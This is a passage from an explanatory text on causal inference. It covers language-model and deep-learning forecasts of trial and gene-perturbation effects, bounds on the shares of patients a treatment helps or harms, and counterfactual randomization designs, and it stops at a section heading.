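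Batistoni and colleagues randomly set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot sample for training the models and 60% as a held-out sample for judging the predictions. They tested GPT-4o as released. They also tested four smaller models, both without further training and after training on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys, on the pilot, or on the related records followed by the pilot.

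In the held-out sample, the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points. The four models trained only on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. For three of the four, the predictions depended heavily on the wording of the treatment, which accounted for 61–72% of the variation in predictions but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did.

The table below gives each type of forecast's root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and measured effects. Where there were several models, it gives the range of their errors.

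| Forecast | Sweden, five effects | Ghana, three effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four smaller models as released | 2.3–24.7 points | 2.0–44.5 points |
| GPT-4o as released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Trained on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
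| "No effect" for every treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Training on the pilot made the predictions look far better, and all of them fell within the range the preregistered plan allowed for a successful replication. But predicting no effect for every treatment would have done about as well. In Sweden, one of the released models, which predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated in every arm, would also have done about as well.

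The measured effects were also noisy. Batistoni and colleagues estimated that chance in the held-out sample alone could have given even a forecaster who knew the true effects an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The error of the "no effect" forecast is within both limits. The trials can rule out the Swedish forecasts of models trained only on related studies, but they can't show whether a model trained on the pilot learned anything about the effects.

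The Swedish held-out sample averages about 830 people per arm, roughly half the number needed to reliably detect a 5-point effect when the vaccination rate is near 50%. At that size, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 2.5 points. If the true effect is 5 points, the estimate will fall below 2.5 about 16% of the time, and a forecast of zero will then look more accurate than the correct forecast of 5. If the true effect is 2 points, a forecast of zero will look more accurate than the correct one about a third of the time.

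The Ghana trial is less precise because it randomized whole villages, and people in the same village tend to make the same choice. If each village has m participants whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, randomizing villages instead of individuals multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 13 people per village and the trial's correlation of 0.65, the variance is nearly 9 times as large. The 3,075 participants therefore provide about as much information as 350 people randomized individually.

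More experiments can overcome this noise. If a trial's estimate has standard error s, the expected squared error of a forecast f for a true effect t is

(f − t)² + s².

The noise term s² is the same for every forecast, including "no effect", so on average it gives none of them an advantage. The better forecaster will usually score better over hundreds of effects, as in the *Nature* study, but over eight effects the ranking can be due to luck. Even so, a health ministry can't tell from an average over hundreds of survey experiments whether the forecast for its own payment scheme is right.

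Batistoni and colleagues found better evidence in the models' mistakes. In the Swedish pilot, the payment group's vaccination rate was only 1.6 points above the control group's, and models trained on the pilot reproduced its error, predicting effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points. In Ghana, the models learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which was no help in predicting outcomes in other villages. Village names explained 96–99% of the variation in their predictions. The smaller cash offer had an estimated effect of 22.4 points in the pilot, but the same models predicted only 1.8 to 6.6 points for people elsewhere, where the measured effect was 13.3.

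The Swedish models trained on the pilot also show that a model can be much more accurate about outcomes than about effects. They cut the squared error of individual forecasts by 15–17% compared with predicting each arm's average, and their probabilities were well calibrated, but they missed most of the payment's effect. They relied mainly on four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and a simple regression on those answers did about as well.

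Two models came close to the real effects without any pilot data. GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, and one of the smaller models got all three Ghanaian effects nearly right. Both models came out after the trials' results, so their training data may have included those results. Batistoni and colleagues want researchers in future tests to register predictions before the trial begins and to use models whose training data are known.

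Outcome forecasts can still help a trial in another way. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*

 is the title of a 2025 paper on the subject, and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a similar approach. In its simplest form, the researchers forecast each person's outcome before the trial and subtract a scaled version of the forecast from the actual outcome. Since chance decides the arms, the forecasts can't systematically favor one of them, so even bad forecasts don't bias the estimated effect. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls by 0.4², or 16%, and about 1,320 patients per arm do the work of 1,570.

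Batistoni and colleagues used a related method that combines a sample of people with known outcomes and a larger sample with only forecasts. The largest gain in Sweden was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the original 1,657. The regression on four attitude questions produced gains of 9–15%. In Ghana, they could not distinguish any gain from zero.

### Switching genes on and off

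Biologists can run far more experiments than social scientists. They use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a gene's activity up or down in a cell, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. Several research groups have trained large AI models to predict the results, hoping that laboratories won't have to test every gene and every pair of genes.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared deliberately simple rules with seven deep learning models that predict the effects of altering genes' activity. One test used experiments that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. They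 did this with five random splits of the pairs.

One simple rule, "no change", predicts that the cell will look like an untreated one. Another adds the two separate effects. If a gene's activity is 10 in untreated cells, 12 after the first change alone and 13 after the second alone, this rule predicts 15 after both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, which uses no data from pairs.

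The reason to use a complex model is to find pairs of genes whose joint effect on another gene differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers checked the effect of each of the 124 pairs on 1,000 genes, and 5,035 of those 124,000 effects differed from the sum. None of the models was better at finding them than the "no change" rule. That rule can flag such an effect because its prediction differs from the sum whenever the separate effects are large.

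Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested the models on single-gene changes that were not in their training data. None of the models consistently beat a rule that always predicts the average result of the training experiments. Three models predicted the same value for most genes whichever gene was changed. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on experiments in another type of cell. Training on large collections of data from undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits Pearl's hierarchy, in which observing a system generally isn't enough to predict the results of intervening in it.

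The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups found similar results. In *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, the training average beat two prominent models in most cases. *Systema* found that similar averages performed about as well as established models on ten datasets.

More recent results are mixed. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest (an older technique that averages many decision trees) given standard descriptions of what each gene does. A random forest using information from one of the large AI models came second, so those models had learned something useful. The training average still ranked third on three of the four measures.

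The same comparison includes a real example of a model that is better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Predictions from GEARS, a neural network, had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, close to the 0.49 from predicting the training average. But their mean squared error was 0.165, worse than the 0.146 from predicting no effect. The Large Perturbation Model, a newer system, had an error of 0.251. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might have improved some of these results.

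They also found a statistical mistake in how researchers commonly score these models. Many models produce one prediction per experiment, which the scoring software copies to match the number of real cells. A significance test then treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding information. Even with the "no effect" forecast, changes appeared significant in 69% of cases. The same mistake is possible with simulated survey respondents, since a developer can generate a million of them and get a tiny standard error around a wrong answer.

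The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled because the large models do better on some newer measures. It recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. For example, a laboratory picking 50 promising genes for its next experiment needs a good ranking, but skipping the experiment would require accurate effect sizes.

Developers have started to include several simple rules in their own tests. *OCCAM* (2026), which presents a new model of this kind, uses three that would also suit a trial of vaccination payments. The first predicts no effect. The second predicts the average effect of all the changes in the training data, whichever gene the experimenters alter, like assuming that a new payment will work as well as the average past campaign. The third predicts the effect that the same change had in other types of cell, like assuming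 that a payment will work in Ghana as it did in Sweden. A model has to distinguish between interventions to beat the second rule, and must also predict how an intervention's effect changes with the setting to beat the third.

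## What a randomized trial cannot show about a single case

With enough patients, a randomized trial can measure a treatment's average effect as precisely as anyone wants, but it may still not show how many patients the treatment helped. The average effect is the share of patients helped minus the share harmed, and very different shares can give the same result.

### Two worlds with the same trial results

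Suppose the medical director runs a large trial of the treatment from the first section, and 60% of patients recover with it and 40% without it. Some patients recover only if treated, and the treatment helps them. Others recover only if untreated, and it harms them. The rest do equally well or badly either way. The shares of these four types are the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. Here are two invented worlds with different shares:

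| Type of patient | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helped (recovers only with treatment) | 20% | 60% |
| Harmed (recovers only without treatment) | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers either way | 40% | 0% |
| Does not recover either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovery rate if everyone gets the treatment | 60% | 60% |
| Recovery rate if nobody does | 40% | 40% |

If the trial draws its patients at random from a large population, then in both worlds each treated patient has a 60% chance of recovery and each untreated patient has a 40% chance. Any given set of results is therefore as likely in world A as in world B. A trial with a million patients would measure the two recovery rates almost exactly but give no evidence about which world the director is in.

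The trial does limit the shares of patients the treatment could help or harm. Let h be the share it helps. The 0.6 who recover with treatment are those it helps and those who would recover either way, so the share who would recover either way is 0.6 − h. The 0.4 who recover without treatment are those it would harm and those who would recover either way, so the share harmed is 0.4 − (0.6 − h) = h − 0.2. The remaining 0.6 − h would not recover with or without treatment. None of these shares can be negative, so h must be between 0.2 and 0.6, and the share harmed must be between 0 and 0.4. Worlds A and B are the two extremes, and the trial's results are equally consistent with every possibility between them.

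For any recovery rates r₁ with treatment and r₀ without it, the bounds are

max(0, r₁ − r₀) ≤ h ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀).

Tian and Pearl (2000) report in *Probabilities of Causation* that these bounds are sharp, meaning that they cannot be narrowed without other kinds of data or stronger assumptions. Unlike a confidence interval, the range between them does not shrink as the trial grows. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives similar formulas for treatments and outcomes with more than two possible values.

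The difference affects the number needed to treat, a figure doctors often use. They usually calculate it as one divided by the average effect, which here is 1/0.2 = 5 patients for each additional recovery. On average, treating five patients helps one in world A, but helps three and harms two in world B. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that the figure should be one divided by the share of patients helped. Calculated that way, it could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.

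### Whether the treatment was needed

A patient who recovered after treatment may want to know whether the treatment caused the recovery. The probability of necessity is the chance that a patient who was treated and recovered would not have recovered without the treatment. In the trial, 60% of treated patients recover, including everyone the treatment helped, so this probability is h/0.6, which is 1/3 in world A and 1 in world B.

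For a treated patient who did not recover, the chance that the treatment was to blame is the share harmed divided by the 40% who do not recover with treatment. This chance is 0 in world A and 1 in world B, so the trial alone does not narrow it at all.

When the treatment group does better, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − r₀/r₁. Courts have used a related rule in cases about harmful exposures, holding a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a ratio above 2 guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not needed for the injury. But a smaller ratio does not show that the exposure was probably not needed. The ratio of recovery rates here is 1.5, yet in world B the treatment was needed for every recovery among treated patients.

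### Which counterfactuals experiments can settle

Shpitser and Pearl worked out a general rule for which counterfactual claims are identifiable from experiments. It starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others, and supposes that the overseer has the results of every possible experiment on those variables. The method has four main steps:

1. Draw a copy of the diagram for each situation in the claim, such as one where the patient gets the treatment and one where the patient does not. The copies share the same unobserved background factors, because they describe the same patient.
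2. Merge any variables that must be identical in both copies. The patient's age, for example, does not depend on the treatment.
3. Group together the variables that unobserved common causes connect.
4. Check each group for a conflict. There is one if the treatment directly affects variables in the group but the claim sets it to "yes" for one and "no" for another. There is also one if the claim sets the treatment to "yes" for patients who actually went without it, and hidden factors connect their choice to the outcome.

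The claim that a patient would recover with treatment and fail to recover without it contains a conflict. The two outcomes depend on the same hidden facts about the patient, but one requires the treatment and the other requires its absence. Experiments do not determine the probability of a claim with such a conflict. If a claim has none, the method produces a formula for calculating its probability.

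This rule covers treatments with any number of options. When there are only two, arithmetic can settle some additional claims. The first section's hospital treats the severe half of its patients, and 40% of them recover. The trial shows that 60% of all patients would recover if everyone were treated. The severe half contributes 20 percentage points of that, so the other half must contribute 40, which means 80% of them would recover with treatment.

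Special experiments can sample some counterfactuals, but Raghavan and Bareinboim proved that none can sample both potential outcomes of the same case. Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the missing observation. Shpitser and Pearl point out that every counterfactual is identifiable in a linear system. For example, if each extra tablet lowers everyone's blood pressure by the same amount, the average effect in a trial is also the effect on each patient.

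The causal hierarchy theorem, the result by Bareinboim and colleagues from the first section, extends the problem of the two worlds to causal systems in general. The upper two levels of Pearl's hierarchy collapse into one for a system if every other system that would produce the same results in all possible experiments also matches it on every counterfactual. Experiments would then be enough to determine that system's counterfactuals. Under the theorem, the set of systems for which any levels collapse has measure zero. A collapse is therefore possible but requires an exact coincidence, like drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and getting exactly 1/2.

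In the treatment example, the coincidence is a recovery rate of exactly 0% or 100% in one arm. If nobody recovers without treatment, every treated patient who recovers needed the treatment, and the bounds meet. The theorem only rules out answering every counterfactual question exactly, so an estimate precise enough for most purposes is sometimes possible. For example, if 95% of patients recover with treatment and 5% without it, the treatment helps between 90% and 95% of patients.

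### Assuming that no one is harmed

The simplest way to get an exact answer is to assume that the treatment harms nobody, an assumption researchers call monotonicity. The share helped then equals the average effect, 20%, and the probability of necessity for treated trial patients is 1/3.

The trial cannot confirm this assumption, because it holds in world A and fails badly in world B. Records of ordinary practice can sometimes refute it. If the treatment harms nobody, treating more patients can only add recoveries, so the recovery rate from treating some must fall between the rates for treating none and treating all. At the hospital, 50% recover under the doctors' usual choices, which is between 40% and 60%. This is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it. If 65% recovered under those choices, at least 5% of patients would have to be people the doctors left untreated and the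 treatment would have harmed.

*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (2025) examines whether a trial can show more about the particular patients who enrolled than about a larger population. In principle it can. Suppose a trial enrolls 100 patients with exactly the mix in world B and treats a random half. If a harmed patient in the treatment group trades places with a helped patient in the control group, each group gains one recovery, so the treatment group always has exactly ten more recoveries than the control group. With the mix in world A, the gap would typically vary by four or five patients. An analyst who was certain that one of these two mixes was correct could therefore learn something from the gap about which mix it was.

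Real analysts do not know the possible mixes so precisely. According to the study, tests of monotonicity can detect some violations but will probably have poor power in general. The study also proves that some people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability would not change their minds about monotonicity whatever the trial found. A trial could therefore persuade some readers and not others.

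### Adding patient characteristics and ordinary records

Measuring more about each patient can narrow the bounds without any assumption about harm. Among the hospital's severe cases, 40% recover with treatment and 20% without it, so treatment can help at most 40% of them. Among mild cases the rates are 80% and 60%, so treatment can again help at most 40%, the share who would not recover without it. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, so it helps between 20% and 40% of patients and harms at most 20%, which rules out world B. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives general bounds that use patient characteristics in this way.

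The hospital's ordinary records can also limit how many patients the treatment could help, even if nobody recorded how severe each case was. A patient whom the treatment helps would recover only if treated, so the records must include that patient among either the treated who recovered or the untreated who did not. Each of those groups makes up 20% of the hospital's patients, so the treatment can help at most 40%.

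Tian and Pearl's full formula combines several arguments of this kind. Let r be the overall recovery rate in the records, and let s be the share of patients who either had the treatment and recovered or went without and did not. Then

h ≥ max(0, r₁ − r₀, r − r₀, r₁ − r)

h ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀, s, r₁ − r₀ + 1 − s).

For the hospital, r is 0.5 and s is 0.4. The lower bound is the largest of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the upper bound is the smallest of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Here is how the different kinds of evidence compare:

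| Evidence | Share helped | Share harmed | Chance that a treated trial patient who recovered needed the treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial alone | 20–60% | 0–40% | 33–100% |
| Trial with severity recorded | 20–40% | 0–20% | 33–67% |
| Trial and hospital records | 20–40% | 0–20% | 33–67% |
| Trial, assuming no harm | 20% | 0% | 33% |

The records help because of confounding, which normally makes such records misleading. The doctors based their choices on severity, so those choices contain information about how patients would respond. If the doctors had chosen by tossing a coin, the records would have added nothing to the trial.

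Mueller and Pearl give an invented example in which a trial and a survey together determine exactly what share of men a drug would save and what share it would kill. In the trial, 49% of men with a deadly disease survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. In the survey, which covers ordinary use, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% of each group survive. Men who choose the drug and survive therefore make up 49% of all men. But the trial shows that only 49% would survive if every man took it, so none of the men who avoid it would survive on it. Of the 30% who avoid it, 70% survive, which is 21% of all men, so the drug would kill that 21%. Similar reasoning shows that it would save 49%.

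The trial results for women are almost identical to those for men, but their survey results are different. The same method shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. The trial alone could not have revealed any difference between the sexes.

These exact answers depend on carefully chosen numbers. If one fewer man had survived in the trial's drug group of 1,000, the trial and the survey would have contradicted each other. Tian and Pearl's example, which they say they contrived, is even more sensitive. In it, a drug's manufacturer faces a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take the drug. In a trial, 16 patients per 1,000 died with the drug and 14 without it. Based on the trial alone, the chance that the drug caused a given treated patient's death could be as low as 12.5%.

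In the records, half the patients chose the drug. Two per 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who avoided it. The avoiders who died make up 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is exactly the death rate the trial found when nobody took the drug. So none of the users would have died without it, and the chance that the drug killed Mr. A is 100%. But if the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, the lower bound on that chance would have fallen from 100% to zero. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, chance alone would typically shift the number of deaths in the no-drug arm by about four.

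Combining the data also requires the trial and the records to describe the same kind of patient. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider this highly implausible. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centers and with ibuprofen at others. Patients on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts, although the protocols were nearly identical. A trial and hospital records usually differ much more. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge these problems and assume ideal studies to keep the explanation simple.

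Knowledge of how a treatment works can narrow the bounds too. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use such knowledge when researchers know only part of the causal diagram.

### Choosing experiments to narrow the bounds

An overseer who has records but no trial may be able to run only a few experiments. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, show how to choose the ones that will narrow the bounds most. Since the results are unknown in advance, they judge each experiment by the widest range that could remain afterwards.

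In one example, the records show only that a treatment helps somewhere between 0% and 60% of people. One experiment would give everyone the treatment, and another would withhold it from everyone. Either one is guaranteed to narrow the range to at most 50 percentage points, and doing both is guaranteed to narrow it to at most 40. So even perfect measurements of both recovery rates could leave two thirds of the original uncertainty. The results could narrow the range further, but the overseer cannot count on that when setting the budget.

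The number of possible experiments grows very quickly with the number of variables. A diagram with seven yes-or-no variables allows 16,384. Maringgele and Etesami proved that finding the best combination within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also found two ways to recognize useless experiments from the diagram alone, which eliminated 50–88% of the candidates on average in their tests. The method can treat an assumption such as monotonicity as another candidate, which uses more of the budget the more reluctant the overseer is to rely on it.

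### Whether decisions need these quantities

Dawid and Senn argue that doctors should ignore the shares of patients helped and harmed, and choose the option with the higher recovery rate among similar patients. In the running example, about 600 of 1,000 patients recover if all are treated and about 400 if none are, in world A, world B, and every world between them. No rule that uses the same information about each patient can produce more recoveries than choosing the option with the higher rate.

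Mueller and Pearl object that patients may care about a difference the trial cannot show. They imagine a drug that relieves pain, with 10% of patients dying in both arms of a trial. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They expect everyone to accept the drug in the first case but many to refuse it in the second. But in both cases, a patient who cannot tell which group they belong to has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, so refusing it makes sense only if a death caused by the drug is worse than a death caused by the disease.

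Some people do think that causing harm is worse than failing to help. Suppose the director counts each harmed patient as λ times as bad as a helped patient is good. If d is the share harmed, the share helped is 0.2 + d, and the net value of treating everyone is

(0.2 + d) − λd = 0.2 − (λ − 1)d.

If λ is 1, the unknown share d drops out and the decision depends only on the average effect. If λ is 3, treatment is worthwhile in world A but not in world B, where its value is −0.6. A director who followed this rule in world B would withhold the treatment, and 200 fewer patients per 1,000 would recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see this as ethical. In *Perspectives on "harm" in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) do not take a side on which approach is better, but they agree that such policies generally lead to more deaths when the outcome is death.

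A director who does want to weigh harm more heavily can sometimes decide using bounds alone. From the trial alone, d is at most 0.4, so treatment is worthwhile for any λ below 1.5. The hospital's records reduce the maximum d to 0.2, which raises the λ threshold to 2. For higher values of λ, the director needs another rule for deciding under uncertainty, such as minimizing the largest possible regret. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that different rules can recommend different treatments even with unlimited data.

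The share harmed also matters for research. If a test could identify the patients whom the treatment would harm, doctors could treat everyone else, and the recovery rate would be 60% plus the share harmed. That would be 100% in world B but still 60% in world A. The hospital's records put the upper limit at 80%, so finding such a test could raise the recovery rate by at most 20 percentage points and might not raise it at all.

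In Mueller and Pearl's example about men, the patient's preference already works as a test. Letting each man choose leads to 70% survival, compared with 49% if everyone takes the drug. Dawid and Senn agree that a doctor who knows a man's preference should follow it, but they base this on the survival rates of men with each preference, without asking how any one man would have done under both options. If the doctor does not know the preference, Dawid and Senn would still treat the man, because 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it. They therefore disagree with Mueller and Pearl mainly about what to do when the doctor has no such information about the patient.

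Dawid and Senn also question whether the four types of patient exist. Suppose chance events after the treatment decision determine who recovers, and every patient has a 60% chance with treatment and a 40% chance without it. Then nobody is a "helped" or "harmed" patient in advance, and there may be no fact about what would have happened otherwise. In response to an earlier version of Dawid's argument, Shpitser and Pearl said that analyzing counterfactuals formally makes it possible to distinguish the testable ones from the untestable ones. This is a good answer to the claim that all counterfactuals are untestable, but it does not show that each patient has a fixed type. Tian and Pearl assume that a patient's susceptibility stays constant between observation and treatment. They consider this reasonable for genetic traits and less so for economies, where conditions change quickly.

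Questions of blame are harder for Dawid and Senn's approach to replace, because they concern a decision someone has already made. Suppose a patient does not recover after treatment and sues the hospital. The trial alone is consistent with any probability from 0% to 100% that the treatment was to blame. The hospital's records narrow that range. The hospital treats only severe cases, and 60% of them do not recover. At most 20% of severe cases would have recovered without treatment, so the probability that the treatment was to blame is at most 20/60, or one third. A court that asks whether the treatment was more likely than not to blame could therefore reject the claim without knowing the exact probability.

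Sarvet and Stensrud describe a stricter reading of American malpractice law, under which a doctor is liable only if the patient would certainly have avoided the bad outcome without the doctor's action. This requires certainty about what happens both with and without the action, which experiments can establish without estimating the share of patients harmed. Whether a court needs a counterfactual probability therefore depends on its standard of proof.

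## Counterfactuals that special experiments can reach

Experiments can test some counterfactual claims, even though none can show how the same patient would have done both with and without a treatment. For example, a doctor might ask how patients who chose injections would have done on tablets. An experimenter who knows what each patient would have chosen can find out by giving only tablets to those who would have chosen injections.

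Raghavan and Bareinboim ask which counterfactual claims an experimenter can test directly in this way. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions on real cases draws samples from it. A quantity is identifiable if analysts can calculate it from their data and assumptions. Some quantities have only one of these properties. When a treatment has the same effect on everyone, its effect on a single patient is identifiable, but nobody can observe that patient's two outcomes together. The answer to the doctor's question is realizable, but ordinary trials and records generally don't identify it.

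The main physical limit is that a case can pass through a given mechanism at most once. A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its causes, such as the body's response to a drug. Giving an antidote and trying again does not get around this limit, because the antidote may not fully restore the patient. But the limit applies to each mechanism separately, so one patient can go through two mechanisms, each under a different condition. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe two methods that rely on this, and call both counterfactual randomization.

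### Asking first, then randomizing

Suppose the hospital offers tablets, injections and surgery for another disease, and a third of patients choose each. In a randomized trial, 50% of patients recover on tablets. In the hospital's records, 70% of those who choose tablets recover. The average recovery rate on tablets for the other two groups must therefore be 40%, but the rate for patients who choose injections could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. With only two treatments, the same arithmetic would give an exact rate.

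The first method separates the groups by adding a step to the trial:

1. Staff ask each patient which treatment they would choose, and record the answer.
2. A computer assigns one of the three treatments at random, whatever the answer was.
3. Staff record whether the patient recovers.
4. Analysts compare the treatments separately for each stated choice.

An ordinary trial replaces the patient's choice without recording it. Raghavan and Bareinboim credit the extra step to work by Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl in 2015. Here are some invented results:

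| Patient's own choice | Recover on tablets | Recover on injections | Recover after surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tablets | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Injections | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Surgery | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Patients who would choose injections recover 40% of the time on injections and 60% of the time on tablets, so their own choice lowers their recovery rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers call this comparison the effect of treatment on the treated. With 900 patients, each cell would have about 100, and the standard error of the 20-point difference would be about 7 points.

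The results also suggest a better policy. Giving everyone the same treatment leads to at most 50% recovery, and letting patients choose leads to 60%. Giving patients what they choose, except that those who ask for injections get tablets, would raise recovery to 67%.

Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a similar problem in a drug court, where a judge sends offenders to either counseling or peer support. Under the judge's own decisions, 35% of offenders avoid reoffending within three months. Sending everyone to counseling raises this to 60%. Under the best policy, the court records the judge's intended decision, follows it for high-risk offenders and reverses it for low-risk ones, and 75% avoid reoffending. The simulated judge notices hidden traits that matter but responds to them wrongly for low-risk offenders. Raghavan and Bareinboim built this pattern into the simulation, so it is not evidence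 about real judges.

Once staff have recorded a choice before the assignment, analysts can treat it as a background characteristic, like age. The result is then an ordinary trial result for a subgroup, which is why Dawid and Senn can use a patient's preference without reasoning about counterfactuals. In the drug court simulation, an algorithm that treated the judge's decision this way needed only about 200 more rounds to settle on the best policy than a faster algorithm that started with information from past records. The faster algorithm could use those records because offenders who get the judge's intended sentence should do as well as those the judge sentenced in the past.

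The method assumes that patients would actually choose the treatment they say they would. Patients may answer carelessly if they know their answer won't count, and the question itself may change their minds. The medical director can partly check the assumption by looking at patients who happened to get the treatment they asked for. Their recovery rates should match those in the hospital's records, which are 70% for tablets, 40% for injections and 70% for surgery. A clear mismatch would mean that the answers are unreliable or that the trial enrolled a different kind of patient.

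A match would not show that the results are right for patients who didn't get the treatment they wanted. Someone who wanted surgery might skip their tablets out of disappointment, which would make tablets look less effective for that group than they are.

### Changing what one mechanism perceives

The second method changes the information that reaches one mechanism and leaves everything else about the case alone. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's example, a government is considering an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic camera footage, and auditors worry that it penalizes some car colors. Color could affect tickets directly, through the system's decision, or indirectly, for example if other drivers react differently to a red car in ways that affect its speed. Randomly assigning cars to drivers would measure only the two effects combined.

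The direct effect of a car being red instead of blue is

P(ticket if the car looks red but moves as it did when blue) − P(ticket if the car is blue).

The first term is counterfactual because it combines the color of one car with the movement of another. To measure it, the auditors take footage of cars that the experiment randomly made blue, edit the cars to look red, and run the system on the edited footage. Suppose the system issues tickets for 4% of blue cars, 7% of red cars, and 6% of blue cars edited to look red. The direct effect of color is then 2 percentage points, and the remaining point of the gap between red and blue cars comes from differences in how the cars moved.

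This works only if the edit changes the color the system perceives and nothing else that affects its decision. Raghavan and Bareinboim suggest changing a car's color and then changing it back, to see whether the system's decision stays the same. That check could miss a problem, because if the second edit restores the original footage exactly, the decision will match even if the first edit left marks that influenced the system. Editing some blue cars to a slightly different blue would be a better test, because it could leave the same kind of marks without changing the color category.

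An experimenter can also give two decision makers different information about the same case. In another of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, economists send fictional applications to a college, giving the admissions office and the financial aid office separate copies with names that suggest different racial groups. The economists can then see how each office treats the same applicant when each believes the applicant belongs to a different group.

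Separate trials at each office would not provide this information. Suppose 40% of applications pass admissions under the first name and 30% get aid under the second. The share that would get both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, depending on how much the two offices favor the same applications. Sending both copies of each application measures that share directly. The design assumes that the offices do not share information about the applications and that reviewers respond to a name only through the racial group it suggests. A name might also suggest an applicant's age or social class, which would distort the results.

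The method works only for mechanisms that receive the information directly. Suppose a dean sees the admissions committee's score but not the application. The economists can't change the name the dean perceives, because the committee could have given the same score to applications with many different names.

### Working out whether an experiment is possible

Raghavan and Bareinboim give a procedure for deciding whether a claim is realizable. It starts from a causal diagram and a list of the actions available to the experimenter:

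1. Split the claim into parts, each describing a choice or an outcome under some condition.
2. For each part, write down the mechanisms it depends on and what each must receive, which is either a set value or whatever would occur naturally.
3. Look for conflicts. The claim is not realizable if two parts need the same mechanism to receive different things. It also fails if no available action can supply a required value, or if supplying it would erase something the experimenter needs to record.
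4. If there is no conflict, take a new case and randomize the values that need to be set. Discard the case if the random values differ from those in the claim, and otherwise record the results.

The claim that a patient would choose injections and would recover on tablets combines the first two parts in the table below. A stronger claim adds the third part, that the patient does not recover on the injections they chose.

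| Part of the claim | Choice mechanism | Recovery mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would choose injections | Must run naturally | Not involved |
| Would recover on tablets | Not involved | Must receive tablets |
| Does not recover on the chosen injections | Must run naturally | Must receive injections |

The first two parts are compatible, so asking first and then randomizing can test the weaker claim. Ordinary randomization alone would fail at step 3, because it would erase the patient's choice. The third part conflicts with the second, since the recovery mechanism would have to receive both tablets and injections for the same patient. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a probability like that of the stronger claim refers to two different worlds, so the language of observations and interventions cannot express it.

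Shpitser and Pearl argued that no experiment can reproduce both the evidence and the action when they contradict each other. The first method avoids this contradiction when the evidence is only a choice that has not yet taken effect, but not when the evidence includes the outcome of that choice. A patient for whom injections have already failed therefore cannot learn from such an experiment whether tablets would have worked for them.

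Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that their procedure is complete, meaning that if it finds a conflict, no sequence of the available actions can sample the claim in every system that fits the diagram. Even an experimenter who could change each mechanism's inputs separately could not observe one patient's outcomes both with and without a treatment, because both outcomes come from the same mechanism. Holland's fundamental problem is therefore one consequence of the once-only rule.

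Experiments therefore still can't measure the exact shares of patients whom a treatment helps and harms, but counterfactual randomization can supply data for bounds on them. For the hospital's original treatment, staff could record what each doctor intended to do and then randomize. This would put the share helped between 20% and 40%, the same range as combining a trial with the hospital's records. Since all the data would come from one group of patients, nobody would have to assume that the trial and the records describe the same kind of patient.

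### Better decisions and other populations

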